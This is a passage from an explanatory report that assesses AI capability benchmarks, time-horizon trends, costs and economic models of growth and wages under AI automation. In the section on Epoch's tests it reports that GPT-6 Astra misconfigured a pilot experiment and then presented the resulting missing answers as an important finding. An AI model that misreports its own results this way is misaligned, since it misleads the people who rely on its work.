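Checking an AI system's work also takes skill. When GPT-5.5 was asked to redesign a bathroom, it delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An evaluator has to open the 3D model to notice the flaws. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge instead of human ones, the AI judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that the human judges passed.

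### Work to an employer's standard

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on tasks that they and their colleagues do regularly at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. The tasks included designing graphics and planning research, and the AI had to gather context and use tools for itself. The researchers graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best two models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

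A colleague whose work met only 65 percent of the requirements would have it sent back. Hong and colleagues say that they would have rejected or revised the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it. The requirements that AI misses may also be the difficult ones, so a score of 65 percent does not mean that it is two thirds of the way to doing the job.

In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. A junior researcher might also set the limit too low, but would probably be suspicious of so many missing answers.

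AI did pass one task, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on its first try, so Hong and colleagues removed the task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two that lead Epoch's overall capability index. None met the standard for an employee. Epoch is only one organisation, and a demanding one, but its test comes closer than GDPval or the RLI to measuring whether AI could take over a colleague's work.

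### Consistency across repeated attempts

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests how consistently AI answers 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 families, each with four versions that differ in wording, names or layout but are equally difficult.

The researchers, who work at Google, put every question to each model six times. If a model answers correctly in *c* out of *n* attempts, then the chance that *k* of those attempts, picked at random, are all correct is

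[*c* × (*c* − 1) × … × (*c* − *k* + 1)] ÷ [*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × (*n* − *k* + 1)].

A model that answers a question correctly in five of six attempts scores 83 percent on a single try. The chance that four attempts drawn at random from those six are all correct is 33 percent.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. To pass a family of four questions, a model had to answer each question correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five models passed an average of 86 percent of the families.

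The drop is smaller than it would be if the mistakes came at random. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 percent of the time. The errors must therefore cluster on particular questions, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. This is fairly good news for employers, who can give a person the kinds of work that AI predictably gets wrong, though it's less helpful if nobody can tell in advance which scanned page the AI will misread.

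Four people tried one question from each family and answered 90.8 percent correctly, which is worse than the best models on a single try. The comparison is rough because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of the four people had solved, which makes the people look better, and that at least one AI model had failed, which does the opposite. They also never asked the same person the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86 percent.

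### Length of unsupervised work

The testing organisation METR introduced the 50 percent time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes successfully half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in a fraction of that time.

METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives AI the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If *p* is the chance of success, *t* the time a person takes and *h* the 50 percent horizon, the curve is

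ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = *β* × ln(*h* ÷ *t*),

where *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours at 50 percent success, which is more than a day's work, but only 1 hour and 3 minutes at 80 percent. Those two figures imply a *β* of about 0.53, and the same curve gives a horizon of 14 minutes at 90 percent, a success rate that an employer could nearly rely on.

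The 14-minute figure is shaky. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks are hardly any easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises roughly in line with METR's curve. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

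The longest horizons are uncertain too, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would take to complete them. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time barely changed in any version of the analysis.

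*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the much longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November. AI did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at this kind of work. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

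Outside software, the length of a task may be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. On the RLI, AI succeeds about as often at long freelance projects as at short ones. It can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but it can't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The RLI results are a good reason not to read it that way. Knowledge work also includes short tasks that stretch over days. A paralegal chasing a missing side letter, for example, may spend only ten minutes on it over three days.

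### Cost against a person

An employer can try AI first and pay a person only when it fails. If AI costs *c* per attempt, checking its work costs *k*, a person costs *h* and AI succeeds with probability *p*, this saves money when

*p* > (*c* + *k*) ÷ *h*.

The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for Opus 4.8. Freelancers charge an average of $600. If checking the work is free, Fable 5 would have to succeed on 25 percent of projects to break even at its cap, but it succeeded on 15.8 percent. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 8.3 percent, which is just enough to break even at its cap. If checking costs $30 per project, the break-even rate for Opus 4.8 rises to 13 percent, and using it would lose money.

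These figures are pessimistic for AI, because most projects stayed under the limit and an employer wouldn't pick projects at random. A sensible employer would give the digital art to AI and the music transcription to a person. AI is also getting cheaper. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) it reads and $40 per million it writes, and is considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the cost of a project fell from $150 to $75, the break-even rate would be 12.5 percent, and Fable 5 would be worth trying even if it got no better at the work.

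AI is also getting faster at using a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task in simulations. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. At the past rate of price decline, that share would take 40 years to reach 10 percent. Threshold 2030's third level involves replacing people in "nearly all jobs". If that includes physical jobs, the price of robots alone will prevent AI from reaching this level by 2030 unless prices fall much faster than they have so far.

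### Extending the trends to 2030

Forecasters usually fit a line to a measure of capability over time and extend it. With time horizons, they assume that the length of task AI systems can complete keeps doubling at a steady rate. The result depends heavily on that rate. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a horizon that doubles every seven months, the rate Hobbs and colleagues used, would reach about 2,070 hours by June 2030, or roughly one person's working year. Doubling every four months, which Newsroom America gives as METR's trend, it would reach about 98,000 hours, or 49 working years.

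An error in the starting point matters less. If the true figure in February was 2.3 times higher or lower, the four-month trend would reach any given length about five months earlier or later.

Forecasters relying on trends have predicted both too much progress and too little. In January 2026, when the longest 50 percent time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend. Within weeks METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, and in March Cotra wrote that the January forecasts already felt much too conservative.

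Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) also forecast too little progress, at least in mathematics. It assumed that companies would keep increasing the computing power used for AI, and it extrapolated scores on existing tests to 2030. It predicted that by then AI would be able to write complex scientific software from a description in ordinary language, answer open-ended questions about biology procedures, and help mathematicians turn sketches of proofs into formal ones. Fourteen months later, Claude had done most of the work on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and written it out in Lean. METR's results suggest that AI is also on course to meet the software forecast. Tests of office work provide little evidence about the biology forecast.

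The missed forecast in mathematics shows a limit of extrapolating test scores. A score can't go above 100 percent, so the method can predict when AI will solve a test but not what it will do afterwards, including whether it will solve harder problems.

Forecasters can also overestimate progress when they extend a trend from tests to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons at 80 percent success, extrapolated from METR's tests, with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the four-month doubling rate, real work would lag the tests by about 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the lag. However, Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores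 on a general index, so part of the gap may come from that conversion.

The way companies train AI helps explain the difference. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task many times and gets a reward when it succeeds. This works well for mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers, but it is much harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm. Progress on checkable tasks may therefore not carry over at the same speed to deciding which problems deserve a partner's attention. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

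Sometimes there is too little data to choose a curve. The best score on the RLI rose from 2.5 to 15.8 percent in less than a year, and three different curves fit those two scores perfectly. Over another period of the same length, the score will reach 29 percent if it gains the same number of percentage points, or 100 percent if it multiplies by the same factor. If it follows an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, it will reach 58 percent.

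### Which conditions AI meets

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by a definition that requires AI to match most experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. That assessment seems about right. The definition is close to Threshold 2030's second level, though less demanding. Mollick says it excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. The drop-in replacement has to do those jobs too, or at least the cognitive ones.

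The table lists cost separately.

| Level | Condition | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow superhuman system | Covers many subjects | Met | GDPval spans 44 occupations |
| Narrow superhuman system | Beats people on precisely stated, checkable problems | Met in mathematics | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Narrow superhuman system | Gets better results than people on 95% of well-scoped tasks | Partly met | 74% wins or ties on GDPval in February, but 15.8% of RLI projects in July |
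| General drop-in replacement | Completes whole projects | Partly met | About one RLI project in six |
| General drop-in replacement | Is consistent enough to leave unchecked | Partly met | 86% on families of easy questions |
| General drop-in replacement | Handles long work unsupervised | Partly met, mainly in software | About 12 hours at 50% success in early 2026, but about 1 hour at 80% |
| General drop-in replacement | Meets an employer's standard across a whole job | Unmet | None of six models met Epoch's standard in November |
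| General drop-in replacement | Can replace people in physical jobs, if "nearly all jobs" includes them | Unmet | Robots compete on cost for 0.3% of job tasks |
| Either | Costs less than a person, including failures and checking | Partly met | Near break-even on average RLI projects, better on selected ones |

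## Why output can stay limited when AI beats people at most tasks

A narrow superhuman system can outperform a firm's staff at most of their tasks and still raise the firm's output only moderately, because the firm also needs tasks that AI does badly. If a side letter is missing, for example, a law firm has to wait for someone to find it, however many contracts AI reviews overnight. Economists call a task that holds up the others a bottleneck or a weak link.

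Computing offers a precedent. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desk today holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. The person at the desk is nowhere near 100 million times more productive, and the US economy has kept growing at about 2 percent a year since then.

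### The elasticity of substitution

Economists often describe production from many tasks with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a version that, for a list of separate tasks, comes to

*Y* = [Σ *a* × *y*^*r*]^(1 ÷ *r*), summed over all the tasks, with *r* = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

*Y* is total output, *y* is the amount of a task that gets done, and *a* is a weight for how much that task matters. The elasticity of substitution is σ, so if a task becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to the others, firms use σ percent less of it relative to the others. The letter *r* is shorthand, but its sign matters, and it is negative whenever σ is below 1.

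For example, a firm might do 10 units each of two equally weighted tasks, reviewing contracts and chasing documents, for an output of 10. If the elasticity of substitution between the tasks (σ) is 0.5 and AI raises reviews to 100, output rises to 18. However many more reviews AI did, output would stay below 20. If σ were 2, the same 100 reviews would raise output to 43, and more reviews would keep raising it without limit, because the firm could substitute reviews for chasing. At σ = 0, the firm needs the two tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so extra reviews add nothing.

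### When the automated tasks become free

The limiting case is easy to calculate. Suppose AI does all the automated tasks for nothing and in any quantity, and let *s* be the share of costs that went to the remaining tasks beforehand. In a competitive market, a task's share of costs equals its share of the sum inside the square brackets. When σ is below 1, an infinite amount of the automated tasks adds zero to that sum, because *r* is negative. The sum therefore shrinks to *s* times its old value, and output rises by a factor of

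*s*^(−σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

This assumes that everyone stays in place, so the workers whose tasks AI has taken over do nothing. Now suppose instead that they all move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there. If labour is the only cost, each remaining task gets 1 ÷ *s* times as much work as before, and output rises by

*s*^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ)).

In Threshold 2030's second level, AI does 95 percent of well-scoped tasks. If those tasks make up 40 percent of the wage bill, AI takes over 95 percent of 40 percent, or 38 percent, and *s* is 0.62. With σ at 0.5, output then rises 1.6-fold if workers stay put and 2.6-fold if they move. Applying the 95 percent to all tasks by mistake would set *s* at 0.05 and raise those figures to 20-fold and 400-fold.

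| σ | *s* = 0.05, workers stay | *s* = 0.05, workers move | *s* = 0.62, workers stay | *s* = 0.62, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.75 | 8,000 | 160,000 | 4.2 | 6.8 |

The 40 percent figure is a reasonable assumption. About three fifths of American workers do cognitive work. If well-scoped tasks fill 25 hours of their 40-hour week, as they do for the paralegal, those tasks take up a little under 40 percent of all American working time.

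The share of the wage bill that goes to well-scoped tasks matters far more than the share of those tasks AI has mastered. If AI mastered all of them instead of 95 percent, *s* would fall only from 0.62 to 0.60, and the factor with free movement would rise from 2.6 to 2.8. If AI stayed at 95 percent but well-scoped tasks made up 60 percent of the wage bill, the factor would be 5.4. An economist studying a narrow superhuman system therefore most needs to know how much of people's paid time goes on well-scoped work, which most AI tests don't measure.

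The σ = 0 row corresponds to the earlier headcount calculation, in which three paralegals could do the work of eight. If the firm kept all eight, it could handle 2.7 times as many deals, provided there was enough demand from clients.

The formula also implies that, with σ at 0.5 and *s* at 0.62, people who already do the remaining tasks earn 2.6 times as much whether or not the displaced workers join them. If the displaced workers don't, they earn nothing. Output rises to 1.6 times its old level, and all of that output goes to people who used to receive 62 percent of the total. If the displaced workers do join them, output rises to 2.6 times its old level, and the displaced workers also earn 2.6 times their old pay.

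These factors are all upper limits, since AI isn't free and firms take years to adopt it. Estimating output in a particular year requires a fuller model that accounts for adoption, such as the one by Korinek and colleagues. The factors are limited only compared with what AI can do at single tasks. An economy that grew 1.6-fold in four years would grow by about 13 percent a year on average.

### Acemoglu's estimate

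The economist Daron Acemoglu arrived at a far smaller number in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which first circulated as a draft in April 2024. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year.

The calculation rests on a version of Hulten's theorem. According to the theorem, when a technology makes some tasks a little cheaper, the gain for the whole economy is simply

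TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

Nobody needs to know how firms rearrange their work, because for small changes the effects of rearranging nearly cancel out. Acemoglu filled in the formula as follows:

1. AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their importance in the economy.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks.
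3. AI cuts the labour cost of a task by 27 percent, the average of the results from two experiments.
4. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the total cost falls by about 14.4 percent.
5. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives 0.66 percent.

The April draft estimated 0.71 percent, or less than 0.55 percent after allowing for tasks that are hard for AI to learn. The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), describes these as tasks where decisions depend on context and there are "no objective outcome measures from which to learn successful performance". Much the same tasks fall outside what Threshold 2030 calls "well-scoped".

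Acemoglu's estimate is low because he assumed that AI would slightly reduce the cost of a few tasks. Bottlenecks have almost no effect on it, since putting the same 4.6 percent and 14.4 percent into the CES formula with σ at 0.5 gives 0.69 percent. Critics have therefore challenged his inputs.

The inputs describe the AI of 2023 or earlier. The 23 percent comes from research on computer vision, where firms often had to pay for a custom system. Firms can now pay by the token to use a general language model. The 27 percent comes from experiments in which people used early chatbots to help them write documents or answer customers. Since then, AI systems have matched or beaten experts in most GDPval comparisons.

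Others object to what the formula leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* begins from the four ways Acemoglu thinks AI could raise productivity. His estimate counts the savings from two of these, taking over tasks from people and helping people do their tasks. It leaves out entirely new tasks and faster research that leads to better technology. Those omissions matter less for 2030 than for Acemoglu's ten-year horizon, because new products and discoveries take time to reach the market.

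The formula multiplies its inputs, so changing them can change the result a great deal. Doubling each of three inputs (the share of exposed tasks, the share worth automating and the labour saving) raises the gain eightfold, to 5.3 percent. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned several of Acemoglu's choices in 2024 and calculated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth. That is about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Marginal Revolution had already called a rise of 0.71 percentage points a year plausible, rather than 0.71 percent over a whole decade. An extra 0.7 points a year would nearly double recent TFP growth in the United States, but that is still far from the factors in the table.

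### Weak links in past growth

In Jones and Tonetti's work, bottlenecks limit growth more than anything else. They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, which they infer from how easily firms replace workers with machines. Firms can do this by giving machines new tasks as well as by doing more of the tasks machines already handle, so the elasticity between capital and labour must be higher than σ. Most of the estimates they cite for the capital-labour elasticity lie between 0.3 and 0.7.

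Spending on computers also suggests that σ is below 1. When a cheaper input easily replaces others, firms buy so much more of it that its share of spending rises. The number of transistors on a chip has grown 50-million-fold over roughly half a century, yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of information technology has fallen from a peak of about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent.

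They then ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some of today's work. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, and unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, or less if it is 0.3. They assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, which is half of labour's share. Making all of that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3 and by half if it is 0.5. If σ is 0.75, GDP would rise to 3.4 times its original level.

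The figure of a fifth assumes that displaced cognitive workers stay idle, though many would change jobs over a decade or two. If they all moved into the other half of paid work and did it as well as the people already there, the labour on those tasks would double. With the same formula, σ and machine capabilities, GDP would then rise by 48 percent. That is still modest for infinite productivity in a third of the economy, but it is more than double the published result.

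Machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had given machines no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the TFP growth since then would not have happened, even with machines improving at the same rate. The tasks that people still did would have limited growth.

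These estimates are fragile. No statistical agency counts automated tasks, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated in each period. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti label the March 2026 draft preliminary and warn that its numbers may change.

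Their simulations of the future let AI automate research as well as production. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, partly because it starts at 4.2 percent. Growth explodes only if machines eventually take over every task. Narrow systems can't do that, so this case belongs to full-automation models.

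In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor disputes how slowly the weak links disappear in these simulations. Bayesian Investor cites 13 percent growth by 2040 as the fastest simulated scenario, but expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30 percent by then. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

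But the CES formula also supports the optimists, because automating the last tasks raises output the most. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, uses this point to argue that slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Suppose σ is 0.5, workers move freely between tasks and AI takes over another tenth of all tasks every year. The first tenth raises output by 23 percent. The ninth, which cuts the share of tasks left to people from 20 to 10 percent, quadruples it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also writes that growth accelerates only once AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links, so the two papers agree on the pattern but differ on how long it takes. A narrow superhuman system by definition leaves task integration to people, so it stays in the early part of the sequence, where the gains are smaller.

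### Better task skills without better coordination

The CES formula includes tasks but not firms, so it can't show who would organise the work. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models an AI system's skill at tasks separately from its skill at coordination, meaning how well it works with others. The model can therefore represent AI that becomes superhuman at tasks while its coordination skill stays the same, which is close to a narrow superhuman system.

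The example has 14 people. Six coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers have the reverse. Two coordinators score 1 at both but are much better at helping people work together, with a coordination score of 0.97 against 0.75 for everyone else. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average coding and writing skills, which is a CES function with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8, while a coder and a writer together have 5.

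Larger firms can divide the work more finely, but their members also lose more time and information to coordination. If *c* is the average coordination score in a firm, output per worker peaks when the number of workers is

1.75 ÷ (1 − *c*) − 1.

A firm of coders and writers works best with six people, and adding a coordinator raises that to seven. More skilled workers produce more in a firm of any size, but they don't make a bigger firm worthwhile, because the formula for the best size doesn't include task skill.

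AI then becomes available, and a firm can run as many copies as it likes at a cost of 1 each, in the same units as wages. The AI coordinates about as well as the average person in the example.

| AI in the model | Pay of coders and writers | Pay of coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| About as good as the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Superhuman at both tasks, coordination unchanged | 0.39 | 0.48 |

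In this model, when only task skill becomes superhuman, AI firms still work best with about seven copies of the AI. Pay falls by 91 percent for coders and writers and by 80 percent for coordinators, so coordinators end up earning more. Coordinators work alongside AI, and their skill is worth more when the copies they coordinate are more productive. The coders and writers move to a smaller market that firms had not served before. Firms can also shrink if their mix of people and AI changes.

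The fall in pay is larger than people's real loss, because the product also gets cheaper. It sells for 0.3 a unit in the main market before AI, and an AI firm with superhuman task skills can sell it there for less than 0.04. Everyone keeps working because the reduced pay of 0.39 is still more than the 0.25 that each person can get by staying out of production, but they might stop if they had better alternatives. In another run, Imas and colleagues raise that outside option to 1 and give AI nearly the coordination skill of the best people. A mixed firm then lets all its specialists go, a few at a time, as AI's task skill rises from 3 to 3.4.

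In the CES example, pay for the bottleneck tasks rose 2.6-fold because AI couldn't do them at all. In *Organizing Intelligence*, AI coordinates as well as an average person, so firms can set up all-AI teams that compete with human ones. Both cases fit Threshold 2030's second level, which allows AI to equal people at task integration. Whether wages rise or fall at that level therefore depends on whether AI can do the bottleneck tasks, which the definition leaves open.

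At present, AI probably coordinates worse than people do. Imas and colleagues cite research in which systems of several AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks because the agents misunderstood each other, lost information when handing over work or failed to check the work properly. The wage figures come from 14 imaginary people with invented scores, so they are not forecasts, and only the mechanism carries over to a real economy.

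### What happened in programming

Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI, and their work leaves a record at each stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who was active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two groups' output changed.

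One study covered three generations of AI coding tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code while the developer supervises; and agents that work alone. Developers who used all three made 180 percent more commits, which are saved batches of changes to a program. They worked on 50 percent more projects and put out 30 percent more releases, the packaged versions that go to users.

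Comparing 180 with 30 percent slightly overstates the evidence for the bottleneck theory. The researchers couldn't measure the effect of autonomous agents on releases, so the 30 percent covers only the first two generations, for which commits rose by 140 percent. The gap is still very large, and it also appears within each generation.

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
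|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues fitted a chain of CES functions to the autocomplete column. At each stage, from lines of code to files and eventually to releases, the output of the previous stage combines with human effort such as reviewing and testing. The best fit has σ at about 0.25, even lower than Jones and Tonetti's figure. With those parameters, the 228 percent increase in code leads to 9 percent more releases, and even an infinite increase would lead to only about 9 percent, because extra code adds almost nothing without more people to review and assemble it. The researchers call this fit suggestive because it holds human effort at the later stages fixed and assumes that σ is the same at every stage.

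Other limits of the data make the true effect on output hard to measure. People may adopt a tool when they are about to be busy. Developers who started using Docker, which has no AI in it, also made 23 percent more commits. A release may also contain more or better features than before and still count as one release. The records cover mostly public projects, not the software that companies write for their own use.

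App store data offer one test of whether the extra software is useful. The number of new apps for Apple's devices rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent. Either the additional apps are poor, or people don't have time to find and try them.

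The results also show that the 27 percent labour saving Acemoglu assumed was not too low for finished work in the occupation where AI is most advanced, at least up to the generation of supervised agents. A team that puts out 30 percent more releases with the same people has cut the labour in each release by 23 percent, slightly less than he assumed. His critics are right that AI now speeds up single tasks by far more than it did in the early experiments, but the saving on finished work is smaller.

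### Redesigning work to shrink the bottlenecks

This assumes that firms keep roughly the tasks they have, but they could change those tasks to suit AI. Finding missing side letters, for example, takes judgement and tact, but a law firm could make it a well-scoped task by having every client upload its side letters in a standard format before a deal begins. AI could then check for missing ones.

The formulas already include one kind of redesign, moving displaced workers to the remaining tasks, which raises the factor from 1.6 to 2.6 in the main example. A software company does this when it has its programmers write less code and review more. Standard forms for side letters are a different kind of redesign because they reduce *s* itself. This kind is more powerful in the long run because the gain grows without limit as *s* approaches zero.

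Past experience suggests that redesign is slow. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses have automated about 1.7 percent of their remaining tasks each year since 1950. Computer makers, the fastest industry they studied, have automated 4.2 percent a year since 1987. If firms began with *s* at 0.62 and reduced it at those rates for four years, it would fall to 0.58 or 0.52. With σ at 0.5 and free movement of workers, the factor would rise from 2.6 to 3.0 or 3.6. Redesign at the computer industry's pace would therefore add a good deal to output by 2030 without removing the limit.

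AI might let firms go faster than that. In programming, the bottleneck has already moved within four years. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, while supervised agents also help developers prepare changes for review, and their effect on releases is twice as large. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and finished software to shrink as AI takes on later stages. But AI would have to get better at reviewing, testing and deciding what to build, and a system that can do those things is becoming too general to count as narrow.

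The same goes for new firms designed around AI from the start. In one run of Imas and colleagues' model, AI's task skill stays fixed while its coordination improves. Once the coordination score reaches about 0.85, all-AI firms become cheaper than human ones, and employment of coders and writers drops from twelve to zero. The model shows no such abrupt change when an existing mixed firm gets AI with better task skills.

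Some bottlenecks are also outside a firm's control. A law firm can't change a court's calendar or how the other side's lawyers work, and a software company that ships twice as many apps still has to find people with the time to use them.

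## What general replacements for cognitive workers would do to growth and wages

A general drop-in replacement could do the coordinating, following up and judging that a narrow superhuman system leaves to people. An economy can build more machines by saving and investing, but its number of workers has always grown slowly. With drop-in replacements, investment would also increase the supply of cognitive labour. Output could then grow much faster, but people would have to compete with AI systems for work.

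### A race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break human work down into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Walking over rough ground, which people find easy, takes far more computing than adding up a spreadsheet. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. This frontier rises steadily as computing improves.

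Korinek and Suh divide work into much smaller tasks than O*NET does. Teaching a class, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading students' faces. They argue that new jobs only recombine such small tasks, so in their model nobody escapes automation by moving to a new kind of work. Economists who expect new kinds of work to replace the old would reject this assumption first.

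Below the frontier, a unit of capital does exactly as much as a unit of labour. Let *m* be the share of tasks that machines can do and *K* the capital per worker. Firms spread their capital over the automated tasks and their workers over the rest. Labour is scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as each automated task gets more capital than each remaining task gets labour:

*K* ÷ *m* > 1 ÷ (1 − *m*).

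Once automation pushes *m* past that point, there are more people than the remaining tasks can use. Some go back to tasks that machines also do, where their labour is worth no more than a machine's. Since workers can move between tasks, this sets the wage for everyone. The condition doesn't depend on the elasticity of substitution (σ), so once enough people are available for the remaining human tasks, they earn no premium for doing them, however essential those tasks are to the economy.

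Korinek and Suh set σ at 0.5 in their simulations. While labour is scarce, the wage is then

*A* × [(1 − *m*) ÷ (*m*² ÷ *K* + (1 − *m*)²)]²,

where *A* is what a unit of labour or capital produces when firms spread it over all the tasks. Their economy starts with *A* at 0.5, machines doing 61 percent of tasks, and 4.6 units of capital per worker. Putting those values into the formula gives the following wages.

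| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage if capital stays at 4.6 | Wage if capital doubles to 9.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 1.40 | 2.04 |
| 70% | 1.17 | 2.19 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When machines can do 80 percent of tasks, a worker earns less than half the starting wage if capital hasn't grown, but 19 percent more than the starting wage if capital has doubled. So if automation outpaces investment, wages can fall long before machines can do every task. At 100 percent, extra capital no longer raises wages, because machines can do whatever the worker does.

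Economists disagree about where real economies are on this curve. With capital fixed at 4.6, the wage peaks when machines do 58 percent of tasks, so Korinek and Suh's economy starts slightly past the peak. In contrast, Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, use data on the United States and eleven other industrialised countries to estimate that the labour share in all twelve is still above the level that would maximise wages, so more automation should raise pay. They attribute 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. Even if they are right, their result applies to incremental automation, whereas a drop-in replacement would move the economy abruptly towards full automation.

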